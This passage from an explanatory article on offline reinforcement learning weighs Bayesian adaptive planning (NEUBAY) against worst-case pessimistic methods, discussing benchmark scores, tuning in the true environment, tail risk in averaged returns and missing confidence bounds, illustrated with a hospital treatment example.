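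The evidence for adaptation is also mixed. Removing memory lowered NEUBAY's average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes where it had scored above zero, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL.

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, including for the baselines. A hospital that has only its records cannot do this, so many of these scores reflect well-chosen settings and may be higher than a planner who has to guess the settings would get.

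### When the average is not enough

Averaging over plausible kernels can hide very poor performance under some of them. Suppose a new treatment policy returns 100 under 95% of the posterior and −500 under the other 5%, while the current policy returns 60 under every kernel. The new policy's average is 70, so a Bayesian planner adopts it. But the hospital faces only one kernel, and if it is one of the bad ones, every patient is affected. Uehara and Sun, who also analyse a Bayesian method, acknowledge that it removes the need to design any pessimism but replaces the worst-case guarantee with one that holds on average over the prior.

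Adaptation reduces the damage only if the policy can observe a mistake and recover from it. It can recover from a few plays of a bad slot-machine arm, but not from a first dose that kills the patient. Ni and colleagues accept that planners may want to restore uncertainty penalties where safety is critical, and Guo and colleagues warn that an overly aggressive belief about the kernel can still lead to high-risk behaviour.

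However, most of the neural worst-case methods do not give a planner a bound either. RRPI, ROMI and the sets of action values all lack a confidence level, and a high benchmark score does not provide one. Uehara and Sun's likelihood set has one, but a planner who uses it must assume that the true kernel belongs to the chosen class and find a way to solve the max-min problem.
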